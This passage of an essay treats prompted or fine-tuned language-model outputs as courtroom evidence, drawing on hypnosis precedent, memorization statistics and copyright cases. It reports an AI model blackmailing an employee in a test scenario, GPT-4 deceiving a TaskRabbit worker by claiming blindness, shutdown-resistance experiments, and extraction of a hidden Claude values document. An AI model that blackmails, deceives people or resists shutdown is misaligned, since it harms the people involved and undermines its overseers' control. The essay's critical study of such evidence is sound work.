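The second premise holds for some procedures and fails for others. A prompt that quotes the novelist's paragraph can make almost any capable model repeat it, but fine-tuning on Murakami cannot teach a model 400 consecutive words of Atwood. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* relies on length, and *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) uses the same reasoning for chatbots whose training data is secret, treating memorization as by far the most plausible explanation when an output is long enough and close enough to a book.

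Lawyers may still disagree about what the model holds. According to The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented Meta and Stability AI in copyright cases, is unsure whether a model "contains" a copy of a book or only instructions for making one on request. More prompting would not settle the question, because both descriptions fit the same outputs.

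The premise holds more often for short facts and abilities, because a prompt or fine-tuning can supply them. It is strongest for beliefs, because a persistent questioner can get many models to state almost anything.

The precedent is also strong for claims about ordinary use. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticizes research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. It discusses an experiment in which a model, playing a company's assistant, learned of an employee's affair from an email and used it for blackmail. The scenario put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways of reaching its goal. The experiment showed that the model could write a blackmail threat, but it was very weak evidence of how often the model would do so in an ordinary office.

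Summerfield and colleagues suggest replacing a menacing story with a harmless one that has the same structure. Some experiments tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down. A tester could instead tell the model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over the desserts, conflicting instructions are probably enough to explain its behavior in the shutdown experiments, without assuming that it wants to avoid being shut down.

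### Telling real content from induced content

The third premise is much weaker for models than for witnesses. To find out what hypnosis contributed to Jill Barganier's identification of Charles Flores, a court would have needed a second Barganier who had never been hypnotized, and a third who had been hypnotized but had never seen the two men. An expert studying a model can create close equivalents of both by running the original weights without the added prompting or fine-tuning, and by applying the same procedure to content that cannot have been in the model's training data. Saved earlier answers also stay unchanged, and for a few models, such as OLMo 2, anyone can search the training data.

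Bayes' rule shows how much the run on unseen content matters:

odds after the output = odds before × P(output if content is present) / P(output if content is absent).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the other evidence gives a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the model stored the novelist's paragraph. The expert runs a procedure that produces a match in 60 percent of cases where the model has stored the passage, and gets a match.

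| How often the procedure succeeds when the content is absent | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model stored the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 12% |
| 10% | 6 | 40% |
| 3% | 20 | 69% |
| 1% | 60 | 87% |

The odds become 1.2 to 9 in the first row, where the match gives the court almost no information, and 60 to 9 in the last. The matching paragraph could be identical in both cases, so a reader who sees only the transcript cannot tell which row applies.

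The expert can estimate this rate by trying the procedure on unseen passages, but a small trial leaves much uncertainty. Even if none of 99 passages produces a match, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent. The court should then treat 87 percent as optimistic, since the answer might be closer to 69 percent.

The rates that Cooper and colleagues measured on Wikipedia can be used to calculate likelihood ratios. If a passage had a 10 percent chance of being in the training data, an exact 10-token match would raise that to about 31 percent, and a 50-token match would raise it to about 67 percent. The 67 percent figure is probably too low, because the one supposedly unseen passage that matched contained older text. If the model failed to reproduce the 50 tokens exactly, the chance would fall only from 10 percent to about 9.9 percent.

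Nobody can calculate such a ratio for an individual hypnotized witness. Laboratory studies give average error rates for students recalling drawings and films, but a court can't measure Barganier's own error rate by hypnotizing her again and asking about each of a hundred mornings when she saw nobody.

How far a tester can get with a model depends on the claim:

| Claim about the model | Can elicitation produce the output by itself? | Can a tester find out whether it did? |
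|---|---|---|
| It stores a text | Easily if the prompt leaks the words, hardly ever for a very long passage | Usually, given well-matched unseen text |
| It knows a fact | Often, because short answers are easy to leak or guess | On average over many facts, but often not for one |
| It has an ability | Yes, if a prompt gives the solution or fine-tuning teaches the skill | Usually, given a copy from before the fine-tuning |
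| It believes something | Very easily | Partly, though a well-implanted claim can pass the tests |
| It behaves this way in ordinary use | Very easily | Mostly, by sampling the untouched model under ordinary conditions |

### The case for exclusion

Outside experts often lack the materials for these tests, because companies seldom publish their training data or release earlier versions of a model, and they may update or withdraw the model before an expert can examine it. An expert who can only chat with the model is closer to the position of a court with a hypnotized witness.

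Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that missing files are not the only problem. Membership inference means judging whether a text was in a model's training data from the model's behavior, usually from how well it predicts the text. For the novelist, the relevant false-positive rate is how often models trained without her book would still look as if they had trained on it. Measuring this directly would require training many new models without the book, which is prohibitively expensive for a large commercial model. Testers therefore keep the model fixed and try other texts, which doesn't measure that rate.

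In their hypothetical example, half of all models trained without the disputed text predict it very well through the luck of training, while all of them predict other unseen texts badly. A tester who tried those other texts would find no false positives, even though the true false positive rate for the disputed text would be 50 percent.

An author's unpublished drafts are imperfect controls, even though they share her style and subject and no company could have trained on them. Zhang and colleagues point out that publishing a book changes the rest of the training data. Reviewers quote the book and fans discuss it, so a model may predict the published version better than the drafts without training on the book itself.

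Near-copies cause a similar problem. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that tests which correctly flagged a training item often also flagged similar items that the model had not been trained on. They imagine an auditor accusing a company before a judge, and the company discrediting the auditor by running the same test on these similar items. They think the tests can identify a memorized group of items, but can't reliably identify which items in the group the model was trained on. Even a competent investigation may therefore fail to establish whether a model was trained on a particular paragraph.

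These are good reasons to reject many outputs, but not all of them. Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. One is a canary, a random string that the owner adds to a text before publishing it. For example, a news site could put a random nine-digit number in each article. If a model later gives the published number a higher probability than any other nine-digit number, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a billion, because a model that never saw the article is no more likely to favor that number than any other. More generally, if the owner counts a rank in the top k of N equally likely strings as a hit, the false-positive rate is at most k/N.

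Watermarks, detectable patterns that an owner adds to a text before release, rely on similar reasoning. The third kind of proof is the extraction of long passages. A novelist whose book is already published can't add a canary to it, so she has to rely on extraction.

The objection about lucky training also applies to the matched comparison. Its error rate is an average over passages chosen in the same way, and her paragraph might be unusually predictable for a reason the controls don't share. This possibility is a serious worry if her paragraph only just outranks the controls, but a much smaller one if the model reproduces 400 of her words and no control comes close.

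The third premise is therefore false as a general statement about models, but it is true of many outputs that experts present without controls or a record of failed attempts. The company can often supply the controls and records that an outsider lacks.

### How people judge elicited outputs

The fourth premise, that people will trust the output too much, has some support. In 2023, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 described the model deceiving a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The model pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues note that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the web for the model because it could not. People who retold the story often left out these details. The New York Times included the story in an article headlined "How Could AI Destroy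 Humanity".

Experts can be fooled too. In the 1970s several researchers believed they had taught apes to use sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped the same of his chimpanzee, Nim, until he reviewed the recordings and counted the signs. He found that the trainers, who worked with Nim constantly and had every chance to notice, had been unconsciously prompting him to make the signs they hoped for.

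Numbers can mislead in the same way as stories. Cooper complains that *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* prints its coverage figures beside its longest matches, which leads readers to assume the coverage is as well supported as the matches. People considering lawsuits had contacted Cooper about citing the paper as evidence.

This evidence is anecdotal, and none of it measures how jurors weigh an elicited output. Jurors may find it easier to discount a model than a witness, because an expert can tell them that 499 of 500 prompts failed, while a sincere, confident witness cannot tell them which of her memories to doubt. It is not known whether jurors would then give the one success its proper weight.

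The danger is probably greatest for claims about belief, where the output reads like a confession. For claims about stored text, jurors can at least compare the output with the book. The fourth premise is plausible on present evidence, but nobody has shown that it is strong enough to support a ban.

### What each kind of mistake costs

How much evidence is enough depends on what happens if it turns out to be wrong. If a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, acting on a claim makes sense when its probability is above

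F / (F + M).

The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Taken literally, that makes F ten times M and the threshold 10/11, or 91 percent, so the novelist's best result, 87 percent, would fall short in a criminal trial. A civil court treats the two mistakes as about equally bad, so its threshold is 50 percent and she would win on that point.

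A safety evaluator may have the opposite priorities. Suppose the question is whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and missing a real danger would be twenty times as bad as a week of unnecessary testing. Testing is then justified if the chance of danger is above 1/21, or just under 5 percent. The alarming transcript raised that chance from 10 percent to 12 percent, but both are well above the threshold, so the evaluator should run the tests with or without the transcript.

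*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that researchers who study memorization usually tolerate missed cases more readily than false positives. A method from that field may therefore miss too many cases for a safety evaluator, while a safety evaluator's method may produce too many false positives for a court. Orne's distinction between leads and testimony reflects a similar difference in which error is worse.

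These thresholds apply to final decisions. A court can admit evidence that falls far short of 91 percent by itself, because jurors will combine it with the other evidence. An output with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 can therefore be admissible even though it is weak. But it adds so little that needing a day of expert testimony, or a modest risk that jurors will overrate it, would be reason enough to exclude it.

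### Whose right would a ban infringe?

In *Rock*, Blackmun protected a defendant's right to testify in her own defense. The case does not entitle a model's outputs to be heard, because a model is not on trial and a witness has no similar right. Any right that a ban on those outputs might infringe would belong to a human defendant.

Suppose prosecutors charge a programmer with stealing his former employer's source code, and he says a public chatbot gave it to him. The chatbot now refuses to produce the code, but after heavy prompting his expert gets eighty lines that match. An automatic ban would keep this output from the jury, although it might help clear him. The output is also easier to check than Rock's memory of the gun, since prosecutors can run the same prompts on similar private code. It would not prove his story, because the chatbot may not have given him the code even if it could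 have.

*Rock* might not be enough to get the eighty lines admitted, because Maryland's highest court reads the case as covering only a defendant's own testimony, and the lines would come from an expert. The programmer could testify about his own conversation with the chatbot, but for the lines he would need the broader right to present a defense. A prosecutor offering elicited outputs against him could not invoke that right, so courts have reason to be stricter with the prosecution, as they are with hypnosis.

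### Similar mechanisms and similar evidence

Riva and colleagues make the fullest case that hypnotized people and language models work alike. In a 2025 review, they argue that both produce responses automatically, monitor those responses poorly, and can let an immediate cue override stable knowledge. They connect these parallels through a well-known theory of attention in which routine habits compete for control while a supervisory system monitors them. On their account, hypnosis impairs the supervisory system, whereas a language model has none and the user's prompt temporarily takes its place.

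The comparison helps in guessing what might go wrong. Someone who knows about hypnosis would expect a model to fill gaps fluently and to accept a false premise in a question, and models often do both. But the parallels are loose. "Poor monitoring" refers to a change in activity in certain brain regions in one case and to the design of a computer program in the other, and the same three descriptions would also fit a half-asleep person answering the telephone. Riva and colleagues acknowledge that models have some ability to monitor themselves, though an unreliable one, and that the parallels are "functional, not literal".

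Even a perfect parallel between language models and hypnotized witnesses would not settle the legal question. A court can face the same problem when nothing resembling hypnosis has taken place. If a laboratory worker's skin cells get into a DNA sample, the court can't tell whether the DNA came from the crime scene or from the worker. Laboratories deal with this by running the procedure on a blank sample, which should contain no DNA. An expert could likewise copy a model and test it against a blank, even if the model worked exactly like a hypnotized brain.

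The precedent applies only if the source may already hold the content, the procedure may have supplied it, and there is no good way to tell which happened. Many elicited outputs meet the first two conditions, but they meet the third only when the right controls cannot be run or have not been run.

### Facilitated communication as a rival precedent

In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand or arm of a person with a severe disability while the person types or points to letters. Supporters believed it revealed intelligence nobody had suspected. *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014) observes that the method's validity depends on who writes the messages.

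A simple experiment can show who is writing the messages. The tester controls what each person sees, for example by showing a picture only to the disabled person. If the typed word names the picture only when the helper has also seen it, the helper is the author. Such tests have repeatedly indicated that the helpers write the messages, generally without realizing it. Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, looked for newer research and found 18 relevant papers, none of which tested authorship. They concluded that there was still no evidence that the disabled people were writing the messages. At least 19 professional and advocacy organizations have warned against the technique, which has led to false allegations of sexual abuse.

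Facilitated communication is a closer precedent than hypnosis in one important way, because the dispute is about who supplied the content and a controlled test can resolve it. The novelist's expert, who has read the paragraph and writes the prompts, is in the helper's position. Tests of facilitated communication repeatedly showed that the words came from the helper, which is a good reason to distrust the whole technique, but tests of models often show that the words came from the weights.

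Some methods for studying models fail in the same way. A verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's internal activity in words. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two methods that use one. They taught the model under study facts about invented people, such as their favorite foods, but did not teach the verbalizer these facts. Both methods scored zero on all six kinds of question.

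Next they reversed the arrangement, so that only the verbalizer had the facts. A faithful description of the other model should have contained none of them, but the verbalizer answered correctly between 12 and 50 percent of the time, depending on the method and the question. Lucky guesses explain part of this, because each question had few possible answers and one method counted a success if any of several attempts was right. They are unlikely to explain all of it, since the method that allowed only one attempt still reached 45 percent on favorite foods. The verbalizer was at least partly drawing on its own information. These were fairly small models, and better verbalizers might do better, but they would need to pass the same test.

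A New Jersey case shows the risk of applying even a well-founded exclusion too broadly. Marjorie Anna Stubblefield, a Rutgers professor, was tried for sexually assaulting D.J., a man with severe cerebral palsy who could not speak. She said he had consented in messages he typed with her support, a method known as facilitated communication. His family tested him with questions that only he was supposed to be able to answer, and judged the typed answers wrong. The trial judge excluded facilitated communication as unreliable, and Stubblefield did not challenge that ruling on appeal.

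But the trial judge also excluded an assessment of D.J. by Rosemary Crossley, a communication specialist testifying for the defense. She reported that he had answered 43 of 45 scored questions correctly without physical support, although she had held the answering device. The judge watched the video, suspected that she had moved the device, and treated the whole assessment as facilitated communication. The jury convicted Stubblefield without hearing about the assessment.

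Judge Koblitz (2017), in *State of New Jersey v. Marjorie Anna Stubblefield*, reversed the conviction and ordered a new trial, holding that the jury should have decided whether the assessment was persuasive. "The jury was not presumptively gullible," she wrote, as quoted by Courthouse News. This directly challenges the premise that people will believe too much, though it is a judge's view of jurors rather than an empirical finding.

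The score of 43 out of 45 is strong evidence only against guessing. Even with just two choices per question, random guessing would score that high about three times in 100 billion attempts. But the objection was that Crossley might have steered the answers, which would also produce a high score. Putting the device on a stand, or using an assistant who could not hear the questions, would have addressed that objection better than another hundred correct responses.

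## Rules for using elicited outputs as evidence

Courts began hearing disputes over prompted outputs before anyone had written rules for such outputs. The earliest prominent dispute is ongoing, and the two sides disagree about what the outputs are evidence of.

### The New York Times and Exhibit J

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Exhibit J to its complaint showed a hundred examples of GPT-4 continuing Times articles almost word for word. Two months later OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case. It accused the newspaper of paying someone to hack ChatGPT into producing "highly anomalous" outputs, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles* (2024). OpenAI alleged this took tens of thousands of attempts, with prompts that contained parts of the articles. Ian Crosby, a lawyer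 for the Times, answered that the newspaper had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

The *Times* and OpenAI could both be right. If the matches lie in the continuations and run to hundreds of words, Exhibit J would be good evidence that GPT-4 had stored the articles, even if OpenAI's account of the testing is accurate. It would still be poor evidence of what ordinary users see. OpenAI's complaint in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that such prompting "is not how people use ChatGPT" answers a claim about ordinary use but not one about storage.

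In March 2026 OpenAI asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to make the Times hand over the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J, and to let it question the consultant who had worked on the exhibit (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit*, 2026). News searches found no ruling on that request. In November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide issues without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

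Meanwhile, the plaintiffs have obtained better evidence of ordinary use. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with personal details removed. OpenAI (2025) objected, saying the plaintiffs had conceded that more than 99.99 percent of the conversations were irrelevant to the claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringe. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Log Jam* quotes Wang's reply that the plaintiffs "have not conceded" this. Even by OpenAI's figure, up to 2,000 conversations could be relevant. The National Law Review (2026) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

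In March Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter to block reproduction of protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Logs from after the filter would understate what the model had been producing. Neither set of logs can show that the model lacks a text, since users may never have asked for it.

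### Who may keep failed prompts secret

American law lets a party withhold much of its work product, the material it prepares for a lawsuit. An opponent with a substantial need for the facts a party has gathered can sometimes obtain them, but a lawyer's opinions and strategy get almost absolute protection. Inside Class Actions, a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that whether a party must disclose its failed prompts depends largely on whether a court treats them as facts or as a lawyer's opinions.

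In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), authors claimed that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books and attached some of ChatGPT's accurate summaries to their complaint. OpenAI asked for all their tests, including the unsuccessful ones. A magistrate judge treated the failed tests as facts and held that the authors had given up their protection from disclosure by using the successful ones. District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed that ruling because the prompts reflected the lawyers' ideas about how to question ChatGPT. The authors still had to disclose the prompts and outputs behind the results in their complaint, as Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) notes.

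The failures could have mattered a good deal in that case. A model can summarize a well-known novel from reviews without having trained on the novel, so a few good summaries are weak evidence that it trained on the book. If ChatGPT had also produced confident summaries full of invented scenes, a judge would want to know how many of those there were.

In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California followed *Tremblay* on the status of failed prompts. Music publishers had accused Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, of infringing their rights in song lyrics. They handed over 4,659 records of prompts and outputs that they had relied on, and withheld the rest. Anthropic argued that claims about how easily Claude produced lyrics would fail if the successes had taken "hundreds of unsuccessful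 attempts".

Van Keulen accepted that the publishers had given up some protection, because a party cannot use secrecy "as both a shield and a sword". But they had so far offered the outputs only as examples of infringement, and it was not yet clear how they would prove that infringement was easy or widespread. She refused Anthropic's sweeping request but left it free to make narrower ones later. The distinction is sensible, because one complete song is an example however many attempts it took, while a claim that Claude readily produces songs depends on how many attempts failed.

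For ordinary use, she ordered Anthropic to produce a random sample of Claude conversations. The two sides expected about 6 in every 100,000 prompt-output pairs to be relevant. The standard formula for the size of such a sample is

n = z²(1 − p) / (p e²),

where p is the expected share of relevant pairs, e is the acceptable error as a fraction of p, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. Anthropic proposed an error of 25 percent, which would take about 1 million pairs. The publishers wanted 5 percent, which would take about 26 million. Van Keulen chose roughly 11.3 percent and ordered 5 million, half from before the lawsuit and half from after it. If the expected share was right, the sample would contain about 300 relevant pairs. Nobody could estimate that share from the publishers' own 4,659 records, because the publishers had chosen the prompts.

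Expert witnesses have less room to keep their prompts secret. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, a case about a petroleum storage terminal in Connecticut, Shell wanted the AI prompts that the plaintiff's expert, Naomi Oreskes, had allegedly used to narrow a large set of documents. On May 18, 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the plaintiff to produce the prompts as part of Oreskes's method. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal decision of its kind.

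The prompts may not exist. The plaintiff says Oreskes used search terms, but her research assistant had referred to "prompts" in a sworn declaration. Greenberg Traurig's *The New Litigation Metadata* explains that Farrish ordered the plaintiff either to disclose any further prompts or queries or to confirm formally, after a diligent search, that there were none. A district judge then suspended the order while he considered the plaintiff's objection, and it was still suspended in July, according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026).

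If the novelist questions the chatbot herself, her position is less certain. Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) contrasts two rulings from February 2026. A federal judge in New York refused to protect 31 documents a criminal defendant made with a public chatbot on his own initiative, while a Michigan court protected a self-represented woman's AI-assisted preparation. In June a Texas court protected the ChatGPT conversations of a party who had lawyers. None of these people was testing a model, so the rulings are only a rough guide.

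### What secrecy does to the evidence

These rulings give the novelist's lawyers an incentive to try hundreds of prompts in private and give the one that worked to an expert. The expert's records, which the company may be entitled to see, will then show only the successful prompt.

In the earlier example, a match from a procedure with a 1 percent false-match rate had a likelihood ratio of 60. If the lawyers privately tried 300 prompts, each with that 1 percent rate, the chance of at least one false match was about 95 percent. Even if their search never missed a stored paragraph, the ratio would then be at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The match is therefore nearly worthless as evidence, entirely because of the other 299 prompts, which the company may never see.

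The company can partly remedy the problem of hidden attempts by rerunning the prompt that produced the match. If the match was a fluke of random sampling, it will rarely recur. But rerunning will not expose a prompt whose wording happens to steer the model to the matching words every time. Hidden attempts also matter much less when the match is very long.

There are still good reasons to let lawyers keep their failed attempts private. If they had to disclose every prompt, they might investigate less before suing, and the prompts could reveal which weaknesses worry them. A court could keep the attempts private and still get a fair test. The simplest way, which no court has yet adopted as a rule, is to treat the lawyers' search as private preparation, give it no weight, and have the expert start again on passages the lawyers never tried.

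For example, the expert could pick 20 untried paragraphs at random from the novelist's book and 20 from a similar book that the model cannot have seen, and use the lawyers' style of prompt on all 40. Suppose the model completes 12 paragraphs from her book and none from the other. If the two sets were equally easy, all 12 successes would fall in her book only about twice in 100,000 runs of the test. The expert can report this result without revealing any failed prompt. It would show that the model stored parts of the book, though not necessarily the paragraph that started the dispute.

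Ontario is considering a different solution, and its Civil Rules Committee has sent draft rules to the province's attorney general. Under them, a judge may ask for the AI system's identity, training data, inputs and prompts, along with proof of its reliability. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) quotes the committee's chair, Justice Peter Lauwers, on parties who keep their prompts secret: "if you don't, we may not admit the evidence". The party that knows what the prompts contain therefore chooses whether to disclose them or risk having the evidence excluded. The draft covers AI-generated evidence in general, and it is unclear whether judges would apply it to outputs offered as evidence about a model.

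### Whether weights contain copies

A well-run test can show that a model reproduces a text, but whether its weights then contain a "copy" is a legal question. Courts in London and Munich answered it differently, a week apart, in November 2025.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a photograph agency sued the maker of Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had imported. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible could be an "article" under the relevant law. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

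In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German music rights society sued over the lyrics of nine songs. The Munich regional court found that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics, and that this was copying under German law even though the weights hold only numbers used to compute probabilities. The court compared the outputs with the songs and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex. It held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the outputs because simple prompts were enough to produce them. The judgment was open to appeal.

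The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court had outputs that matched particular songs, while Smith was considering an image model that, on the evidence before her, stored none of the photographs. The German ruling also suggests a practical reason to begin with plain questions. If GEMA had needed thousands of engineered prompts to elicit the lyrics, the memorized lyrics might still have counted as copies, but OpenAI would have had a better argument that whoever wrote the prompts was responsible for the outputs.

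### Proposed Rule 707

American federal courts have no special rule for AI evidence. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party offering expert testimony to show that, more likely than not, the testimony is helpful, is based on sufficient facts, and is the product of reliable methods reliably applied. That rule already covers the novelist's expert and any AI tools the expert relies on.

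Rule 707 would fill a gap for AI output that a party offers without an expert, such as a facial recognition match presented by a technician who only ran the software. The version published for comment in August 2025, reprinted in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to any "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it.

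In May 2026 the federal committee that drafts evidence rules declined to advance the proposed rule on machine-generated evidence. Furman (2026) reports in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that public comments were mixed. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some saw no problem yet to solve. The committee redrafted the rule to cover only "artificial intelligence" and to require notice to the other side and, except in unusual cases, an expert. It planned to consult specialists in the autumn before deciding whether to publish the new version.

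LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the rulemaking project. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already put the earliest possible effective date more than three years away.

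Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes using the hearsay rule instead. Witnesses generally can't repeat someone's out-of-court statement to prove that it is true, and Bellin would extend this rule to what an AI told them. His abstract, posted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT had identified the culprit.

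Neither proposal fits the novelist's paragraph well, because she offers it as the result of an experiment on the model. Rule 707 concerns expert opinions, and the hearsay rule concerns statements offered as true. The confession that Heaton drafted for ChatGPT would be different if someone used it to prove that ChatGPT had hacked his email, because that person would be relying on the confession being true.

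The most useful part of Rule 707 for such experiments is the list of questions in its draft commentary. A judge would ask whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether someone else can reproduce the output. The judge would also ask whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system. These questions don't bind any court, but a judge could already ask them under Rule 702.

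### The *Hurd* safeguards rewritten for models

New Jersey's six safeguards for hypnosis, which its courts later abandoned, translate into rules for models with some changes:

| *Hurd* safeguard | Equivalent for a model | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A trained professional conducts the session | A qualified expert designs and runs the test | Existing practice for US expert witnesses |
| The professional is independent of both sides | The tester is independent and discloses who paid | Independence is a proposal |
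| A record shows what the hypnotist already knew | The tester records which parts of the target text they have seen | Proposal |
| The witness first gives an unprompted account | The tester first puts plain questions to an untouched copy | Common in research, a proposal for courts |
| The hypnotist records all contact | The tester logs every prompt, output, setting and failure | Disputed for experts, while lawyers' failed prompts have protection |
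| Nobody else is in the room | The model has no other source for the answer | Proposal |

Requiring strictly independent testers would be a large change, because each side in an American lawsuit normally hires its own experts. Requiring disclosure of who funded a test would be a smaller one. OpenAI says that the plaintiffs in the Times litigation withdrew a key study in October 2026 after OpenAI complained that their lawyers had not disclosed paying for it. The same requirement should apply to a company's own tests, since its employees have as much reason to find nothing as the novelist's expert has to find a match.

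**Prior information.** The novelist's lawyer could give the expert the first half of the paragraph and keep the second half sealed until the test is over, so that the expert can't leak it into a prompt, even unconsciously. Sealing won't work when a computer searches for a prompt that produces a known target, because the search needs the target. Such methods depend entirely on controls.

**Baseline answers.** Before any heavy prompting, the tester should ask for the text in several ordinary ways, a fixed number of times each, and record any refusals along with the answers. An expert who plans to fine-tune the model should first save the original weights, or ask the company to preserve them if it holds them.

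A complete log must include the exact model version, the date, any standing instructions and the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. It should also include fine-tuned models that the expert trained and discarded, because choosing the best of fifty models is as misleading as choosing the best of fifty prompts.

**The chatbot should get no outside cues.** A chatbot with web access can look up the paragraph and print it, which doesn't show that the text is stored in its weights. Some chatbots also carry over information from a user's earlier conversations. The tester should turn both features off, start a new conversation for every attempt, and check that nobody has attached files containing the text.

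### What the safeguards could not do for a witness

Even with the *Hurd* safeguards, courts could not tell what a witness would have remembered without hypnosis. For models, three further rules can address this problem directly.

The first rule is that a claim about stored text should come with matched controls, run and scored in the same way. Memorization researchers increasingly do this, but no court has made it a condition of admission. Both sides should agree on the controls before the test, because each will be tempted to object to them afterwards. If they can't agree, the judge can allow two sets, and a result that holds under both is more persuasive.

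The second is that the opposing side should be able to rerun the test. This is easy with a model whose weights are public. With a private model it depends on the company, which may have changed or retired the version in dispute. If a company retires a model after someone complains about it and keeps no copy, it should not be able to object that the complainant's results cannot be reproduced. American judges can already penalize parties for losing electronic evidence they had a duty to keep, though applying this to an old model's weights would be new.

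The third rule is to seek corroboration outside the model, in training data, company records or logs of ordinary use. Courts already order some of this, as in the Times and Concord cases, but the process depends on a company admitting what it can search. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the Times and other news organizations accuse OpenAI of concealing for two years that it had tools for finding their content in its training data and outputs.

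A fair objection is that these rules favor whoever has more money. The company owns the model and employs people who understand it, while the novelist may struggle to pay one expert. The judge could reduce the imbalance by having the company run a jointly designed test on its own computers, under neutral supervision. The novelist would supply her sealed paragraph, and the company would not have to release its weights. This is also a proposal, and its cost would be hard to justify for a single paragraph, though it makes more sense for thousands of books at once.

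### Three grades of use

Orne accepted hypnosis for finding leads but not for preparing testimony. Elicited outputs also need a grade between these two, because a tester can often measure how much they prove. The grades proposed below apply to a particular claim, so the same output may get a different grade when someone offers it for another purpose.

An output without controls or a full log can serve as a lead that justifies further investigation. The novelist might hire an expert because of it, or a safety team might run more tests, but it should not go to a jury as proof of what the model contains. The publishers' prompted examples in *Concord* served partly as leads. They supported a complaint, and the court later ordered the production of millions of records that the publishers had not selected.

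An elicited output can be evidence, with its weight stated, if the tester kept a full log, ran suitable controls and gave the other side a chance to repeat the test. The expert should report the rates and not only the best example. For instance, the expert could write, "The model completed this paragraph in 6 of 10 attempts, and did as well on 1 of 99 comparable paragraphs it had never seen." By the matched-comparison formula, p = (1 + 1)/100, or 0.02. The expert should not claim that the model memorized the book, because the test cannot show that.

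Some outputs should carry no weight for the claim in question. When a prompt gives the model a text to repeat, the output is no evidence that the model had stored that text. Heaton's confession is likewise no evidence of belief. An output should also carry no weight if the tester won't say how they obtained it and nobody can repeat the test. A long match with a published book is an exception, because readers can compare the output with the book. Someone still has to establish that the output is genuine and that neither the prompt nor a web search supplied the text.

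These grades would exclude less than a per se rule and more than a rule that leaves everything to weight. Judges might apply them inconsistently, as Alaska's court feared with hypnosis. But judges can tell whether a log exists and whether the expert ran controls much more easily than they can tell whether a witness's memory is real. Experts will still have to argue about whether the controls were good.

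### The document behind Claude's character

In November 2025, days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, Richard Weiss recovered a long document from the model and posted it on the forum LessWrong. It described the character and values that Anthropic wanted Claude to have. Weiss had noticed that the model kept producing a section with the same unusual heading when asked about its instructions. He then had several copies of the model continue the text and kept the parts that matched.

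Claude can easily write a plausible document about an AI company's values, and it has presumably read many. A fluent text in Anthropic's style was therefore weak evidence that any such document existed.

Weiss's method met some of the aims of the *Hurd* rules. He did not work for Anthropic, he found the first sign of the document by asking a fairly ordinary question, and he published an account of his procedure. He had never seen the original wording, so he could not leak it to the model. But he fed earlier output back to the model, so a detail fabricated near the start could have shaped everything after it.

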